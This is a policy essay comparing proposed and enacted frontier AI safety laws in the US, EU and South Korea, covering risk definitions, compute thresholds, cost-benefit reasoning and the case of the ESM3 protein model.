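A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence. Their summary, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), defines superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate humans, including by overthrowing the US government. The bill's compute threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the same as the EU's and a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's.

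Bernie Sanders's bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to oversee the industry. The department would be at Cabinet level, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Companies developing advanced AI would have to suspend that work until regulators had set safety requirements. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that officials could break up companies that violated the law and that executives could go to prison for decades.

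Sanders makes a purely precautionary argument that it is "insane" to continue building a technology that many experts say nobody can control. His argument doesn't depend on knowing the probability of disaster, because almost any probability is too high if the loss is permanent and includes everyone. Some industry leaders have given alarming odds. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". His estimate is a guess and covers more than extinction, but a legislator who took it seriously would have trouble defending a test that lets benefits outweigh the risk.

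The bill's definition of superintelligence is its weak point. A system could match people at most mental work, as the first half describes, without being able to overthrow anybody, as the second half describes. The first half could therefore ban a very useful and controllable model. The second describes what Sanders fears, but it is as hard to apply in advance as the definition in the British private member's bill. Amodei objects that a ban is neither feasible nor desirable and might let authoritarian states build such systems first. He has a commercial interest because he runs an AI company, but that doesn't make his objection wrong. For advanced AI below superintelligence, the bill proposes a suspension followed by safety requirements. This is easier to defend than the permanent ban because regulators could end the suspension when the evidence changed.

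### The case for voluntary rules

Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Both favor cooperation instead. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, led officials to draft voluntary standards for new models. By late July, the leading laboratories were commenting on the draft, which was not public.

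In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump on AI safety, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord is voluntary and relies mostly on internal and external auditors, though it leaves room for later regulation. The SI Force, the White House body that followed the accord, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

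The best argument for this arrangement is speed. If companies meet the deadline, they will have outside auditors about a year before Illinois requires the first audit, and sooner than any bill in Congress would require one. Officials can also rewrite a voluntary standard in weeks when a new model makes it obsolete. The drawback is that a company may leave when its promise becomes expensive. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Schiff replied that there was "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

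The administration's approach is also less voluntary in practice than its language suggests. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing would in effect formalise this approach. If companies already wait for Washington's approval, Congress is partly deciding whether that approval should come with written reasons, deadlines and judicial review. A company that dislikes regulation might still prefer section 8 of the FRONTIER Act to informal approval.

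Competition with China is a more serious objection, because Schiff's collective action problem is international and a federal statute binds only the American side. The strength of the objection depends on what the law requires. Publishing a framework and reporting break-ins would be a small burden for a company that spends $10 billion on development, and better protection of model weights would make theft by a foreign state harder. The objection is stronger against a cap on the growth of capabilities, which is meant to slow American developers and would slow nobody else unless China agreed to something similar. The sponsors of the SAFE draft have to answer that objection, and it applies even more strongly to Sanders and Casar.

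The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses an earlier blueprint, warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test, so the centre would need staff and tools to keep pace with every release. It also questions building a private industry of assessors from scratch, because with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent. These arguments favour the SAFE draft's design over the other two, but only if Congress funds it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire a verifier would never begin if no verifier qualified for a licence.

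Understaffing would have a different effect under each bill. If the regulator under MONITOR had too few evaluators, it would have to hold back safe models or approve models without examining them. Under FRONTIER, a model that nobody had time to examine would stay on the market.

### What Congress had passed by December 2026

By 4 December 2026 Congress had passed none of these bills. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) lists one enacted law at the end of 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images published without consent. The December 2025 defence authorisation act also included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Eleven bills drawn from the June draft cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Obernolte had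 hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December, but the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law or whether it should override state laws.

The bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes but need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto.

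## How the laws compare

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in mostly the same way, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act later borrowed that definition. The European Union and South Korea each wrote their own. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety rules may be the narrowest of all, because the government believed at the time that no model in the world met the conditions for them to apply.

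### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET translation, 2025) lists protecting human rights and strengthening national competitiveness among its purposes. Much of the act concerns support for industry, notices that content is AI-generated, and "high-impact" uses such as hiring and health care. Article 32 covers the most powerful models. According to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, the legislature left the article's compute threshold to a presidential decree, and the government chose 10²⁶ FLOP. Asia Business Daily reports that the figure reflects a US national security memorandum, so South Korea, like California, took its threshold from the US federal government.

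Eichen explains in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that Article 32 covers a model only if, in addition to meeting the compute threshold, it represents the state of the art and is capable of widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and update its assessments every quarter. The assessors must be independent of the company's development, business and marketing teams. The developer must also set up a system for responding to incidents. Within three months of determining that the model qualifies, it must send the science ministry documentation of its risk management and its incident response system.

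South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is probably less than a careful quarterly assessment would cost. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the government will fine only companies that ignore a corrective order, and has promised at least a year without investigations or sanctions. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that endangers safety, which is a more serious threat than the fine.

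Officials called the safety duties a world first, although the EU's safety duties had applied since August 2025. By August 2026 the ministry was still drafting the binding notice that explains how to carry out the country's duties.

### Seven texts side by side

SB 1047 never became law, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so the table uses its July 2026 version. The last column concerns the model trigger, the test that determines which models a law covers.

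| Text | Harm | Size | Likelihood wording | Model trigger | Main duty | Who can update the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | serious effects on health, safety, security, rights or society | no figure | "actual or reasonably foreseeable" | presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP; Commission can designate others | assess and mitigate systemic risks | Commission |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | weapons, attacks on infrastructure, autonomous crimes, comparable harms | mass casualties or at least $500 million | "unreasonable risk" | over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | take reasonable care; withhold unreasonably risky models | state agency, for compute only |
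| California SB 53 | help with weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, evading control | over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | "foreseeable and material" | over 10²⁶ FLOP | publish and follow a safety framework | legislature, with yearly advice |
| New York RAISE Act | as SB 53 | as SB 53 | as SB 53 | over 10²⁶ FLOP | publish and follow a detailed framework | legislature |
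| Illinois SB 315 | as SB 53 | as SB 53 | as SB 53 | over 10²⁶ FLOP | framework and yearly outside audit | legislature |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | as SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons | as SB 53 | as SB 53 | over 10²⁶ FLOP | framework and audit; for the largest developers, outside judgement of benefits against risk | Under Secretary, upwards only |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | widespread and significant effects on life, safety or basic rights | no figure | "possibility" (draft notice) | at least 10²⁶ FLOP, state of the art, and capable of such effects | manage risks throughout the model's life | government, by decree |

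The five American texts specify how large the harm must be and what must cause it, while the EU and South Korean texts describe the kind of harm and leave its size to judgement. The American approach gives companies more certainty, but it is more likely to exclude a disaster that falls just below an unexplained threshold.

### "Foreseeable", "material" and "unreasonable"

None of these definitions states a probability. The AI Act defines risk partly by probability, the FRONTIER Act directs verifiers to consider the probability of benefits and harms, and South Korea's draft notice combines the possibility of harm with its severity, but none of the three gives a number.

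Drafters could have defined their terms for likelihood numerically. British intelligence analysts do this with a "probability yardstick", which assigns a range of percentages to words such as "unlikely". But the yardstick's lowest band runs from zero to 5%. Two people who put the yearly chance of an attack on the power grid at 1 in 20 and 1 in 1,000 would therefore use the same term. A scale for catastrophes would need much finer divisions at the bottom, where the evidence is weakest.

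The word "foreseeable" now excludes very few risks, because the AI Act's recitals, the findings in SB 53 and the companies' own frameworks all describe the main ones.

In the American laws, then, only the word "material" excludes remote or trivial risks. The company applies it first, when choosing which risks to assess, and a court considers it only if officials bring a case. Judges might borrow from securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability balanced against its magnitude. Under that test, a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 billion could well be material. But that probability is the optimist's guess, and the company could offer a lower one.

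A court deciding whether a risk is "unreasonable" can compare it with the cost of avoiding it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Other tugs commonly sailed without one, but the court still found the owner at fault, because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. So a company cannot always defend itself by showing that its rivals were equally careless. The judges in that case could put a price on both the radio and the cargo, whereas a judge applying SB 1047 would have known what a precaution cost but not how much it reduced the risk.

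Of the seven texts, only SB 1047 used "unreasonable risk" as its standard. The state laws that followed avoid the comparison this standard requires, because compliance with them depends mainly on whether a company kept its promises.

South Korea's wording, by contrast, is too broad. BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), the software association's comments on the draft notice, points out that the country's constitution protects many basic rights, including privacy, property and choice of occupation. An inaccurate chatbot answer could therefore count as a risk that has materialised, which the developer would have to report. BSA warns that companies might respond by assessing fewer risks. It wants the ministry to limit the definitions to severe harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage. BSA represents companies that would have to comply, but its point about incentives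 is sound. Its remedy would also give the Korean rules the weakness of the American laws, which miss informative events that hurt nobody.

### When a rule pays for itself

Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the tugboat opinion, expressed similar reasoning as a formula in 1947. A person should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Legislators can apply the same test to a whole statute. A rule pays for itself if

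p × r × H > C

where p is the yearly probability of the harm, r is the share of that risk the rule removes, H is the damage and C is the rule's yearly cost. Dividing C by r × H gives the break-even probability.

Suppose a rule costs developers a total of $20 million a year and removes a fifth of the risk. Both figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either.

| Harm | Break-even probability per year |
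|---|---|
| $500 million (the minimum in SB 1047) | 20% |
| $1 billion (the threshold in the later American texts) | 10% |
| $10 billion | 1% |
| $100 billion | 0.1% |

Neither the pessimist's 5% nor the optimist's 0.1% would justify this rule for a $1 billion attack. For a $10 billion attack, only the pessimist would support it. At $100 billion, even the optimist reaches the break-even point. With these numbers, the case for the rule depends on disasters much larger than the smallest ones the American laws cover.

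But a statute addresses harms of many sizes, so their expected losses add up. Suppose the yearly chance is 3% for a $1 billion event, 0.5% for a $10 billion event and 0.05% for a $100 billion event. Each is too unlikely to justify the rule alone. Together, their expected loss is $30 million + $50 million + $50 million, or $130 million a year. Removing a fifth of that saves $26 million a year, more than the rule costs.

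Stricter duties require more evidence to justify them. If holding back models cost $2 billion a year and halved the risk, the break-even probability for a $100 billion harm would be 4%, forty times higher than for the cheaper rule. This supports the legislatures that started with disclosure, provided that disclosure reduces the risk by a reasonable amount. If disclosure removes only 1% of the risk, the break-even probability for a $1 billion harm is 200%, so the rule could never pay for itself by preventing such events.

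The formula can't supply p, and r is almost as uncertain, because nobody knows how many disasters a safety framework prevents. The formula also gives a reporting duty no value unless the duty directly prevents harm. But much of the duty's value is in the evidence it produces, which might later show whether the pessimist or the optimist was right.

The formula also works poorly for irreversible harm. A hundred separate losses of $1 billion add up to the same amount as one loss of $100 billion, but a society can learn from the first few and rebuild between them. For extreme harms, the test stops being useful. If the harm is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the cheaper rule breaks even at a probability of one in a million. Nobody can tell whether the real probability is higher or lower, so anyone who can describe a large enough disaster can claim that the rule is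 worth its cost.

### Compute thresholds as forecasts

The drafter of a compute threshold expects dangerous capabilities to appear at about that amount of compute, and expects compute to remain a reasonable guide to capability afterwards.

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The count is probably from 2025, so the total is likely higher now. Where a developer has published no details, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark results, so part of the count depends on the relation between compute and performance that critics of the thresholds dispute.

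The number of models above 10²⁶ is less clear. In September 2025 Asia Business Daily reported that no model had reached that level, and four months later South Korean officials still thought no model met all their conditions. But Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, is several times 10²⁶. The officials may have rejected that estimate or decided that Grok 3 failed one of the other two conditions. Without better disclosure, outsiders can say only that at least one model has probably passed 10²⁶ and that others have likely followed.

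If the compute used for leading models keeps growing fourfold a year, a threshold would have to start at about a thousand times the compute of the largest existing model to still be at the frontier in five years, and it would cover no developers for most of that time. Epoch AI also concludes that regulators who set a fixed threshold must either raise it later or deal with a large number of models.

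Meanwhile, developers were finding ways to get more capability from the same training compute. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that advances in efficiency and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) challenged the EU's method before the EU had properly implemented it. The laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning as training compute, so reinforcement learning weakens a threshold only when a small amount of it produces a large gain in capability. They don't count the compute a finished model uses to reason while answering a question.

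Distillation also adds almost nothing to a model's total training compute. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It then fine-tunes the model on 1,000 worked solutions from a stronger one, each 10,000 tokens long. This takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the original training. The total remains at about a quarter of the EU's threshold, however much the model learns from those solutions.

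More efficient training weakens thresholds more gradually. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability each year (a hypothetical rate), a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ after a little over three years. The American laws would cover the first developer but could exempt those who reproduced its work a year later. Thresholds can thus come to cover models that are no longer exceptional while missing smaller models that are just as capable.

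### A biological model below the threshold

ESM3 is a family of models that work with proteins instead of human language. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Researchers can use it to design new proteins and compare thousands of variants before making any in a laboratory. The largest version has 98 billion parameters, and its developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers it only through a service with safety filters. Anyone can download the smallest, which has 1.4 billion.

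In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that the downloadable version of ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing an agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. Modest help at several steps can add up. To use invented numbers, if an attacker had a 50% chance of completing each of the seven steps, the attack would succeed about 0.8% of the time. Raising the chance to 70% at four of the steps would increase that to 3%. If one of the other steps were nearly impossible, though, the overall chance would stay tiny.

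Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on judgement and did not measure how much the model helps anyone. They acknowledge that their scheme compresses obstacles such as getting materials and avoiding detection into a single step. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. Their paper gives good reason to assess ESM3 but does not show that it is dangerous.

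The AI Act probably does not require that assessment. Every version of ESM3 is below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, and the Act's criteria mention biological sequences as a type of input and output. But it can designate only general-purpose models, and its guidelines generally limit that term to models that can generate language, images or video. The guidelines give models of "physical systems" as an example of what the term excludes.

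ESM3 is arguably general enough to be included. Under recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general, and even the smallest version of ESM3 has that many parameters. But all of ESM3's tasks concern proteins, and the Act leaves unclear whether a variety of tasks within one field is enough.

Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the smallest version, trained on 771 billion tokens. The usual formula gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹ for a model of that size, and 4.5 × 10²³ for the largest version, which is much closer to the published figure. The guidelines also set a level of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models. If the formula is right, removing the language requirement, as Qureshi and colleagues suggest, would not by itself make the smallest version, which anyone can download, count as a general-purpose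 model.

Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for biological models. This would apparently have covered the largest ESM3 model, which has safety filters, but not the small one, which anyone can run at home. The American state laws and South Korea's act don't cover any of the ESM3 models.

Qureshi and colleagues' simplest proposal is that the Commission read "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the criteria, general-purpose or not. An amendment would take longer but would be more secure, since a company could challenge a broad reading in court. Neither change would recall copies people have already downloaded, so the main benefit would come from assessing later models before release.

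### Compute as a first filter

Compute is easier to defend as a way to choose which models to examine first. Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks. A company can also estimate it in advance. The AI companies involved in the 2026 break-ins were among the large developers that legislators had in mind, although the compute used to train each model is not public.

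The harm from a poor filter depends on how the law uses the result. Under the American laws, compute alone determines whether a model is a frontier model. South Korea adds two conditions, which exempt harmless large models but do not bring dangerous small ones under the law. The EU can correct both kinds of error, because a company may rebut the presumption and the Commission may designate a smaller model. The EU's design is therefore the best of the three on paper, though the definition of a general-purpose model can prevent the Commission from designating a smaller model, as ESM3 illustrates.

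The most common supplement in the American texts is a revenue test. It identifies who can afford to comply but is a weak measure of danger, because a model could help design a pathogen without earning any money.

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) calls compute thresholds blunt and prefers "performance-based oversight". Capability tests measure something closer to what legislators care about, and they would cover a distilled model that matched its teacher. But officials cannot test a model before it exists, and they would need to agree on which results count as dangerous. Testing every model would burden thousands of harmless projects, so officials would still need a simple way to choose which ones to test. They could use compute to make that choice, then use the test results to decide which developers have the heavier duties.

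Hacker and colleagues would look beyond the model itself, arguing that a small system built deeply into critical infrastructure may matter more than a large one with few users, and that systemic failures often come from interactions between systems. Their argument is a good reason to supervise the software that runs a power grid, but it is less useful for finding a model that a criminal could use to attack the grid from outside, because that model need not be built into anything.

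### Who can move the threshold

Of the laws in force, the EU's gives the executive the most power over what triggers its obligations. The European Commission can designate individual models and raise or lower the compute threshold. South Korea's government can change its threshold by decree. The American states mostly leave these decisions to their legislatures.

By the summer of 2026, neither the EU nor South Korea had used this flexibility to move its threshold. According to BSA, a study group that South Korea's science ministry launched in March is expected to consider whether compute remains the right test. BSA, which takes part, asked the ministry to delay the notice until the group had finished. California's first yearly recommendation is due in 2027.

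Congress has considered two ways of limiting officials' discretion. Under the testing bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution before it took effect, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act lets an official act without Congress's approval, but only to raise the thresholds.

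The timetable in the bill published by the U.S. House of Representatives is also slow for this field. The bill requires a review at least every two years, and a new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after officials publish the final rule. If the compute behind leading models grows fourfold a year, it would increase sixteenfold in two years and double in 180 days.

These powers deal almost entirely with which models and developers a law covers. No official in Brussels or California can revise the meaning of "reasonably foreseeable" or the $1 billion threshold as evidence about the harms improves. South Korea is the partial exception because its draft notice defines risk. If the ministry adopts the notice, officials could later rewrite that definition without going back to the legislature.
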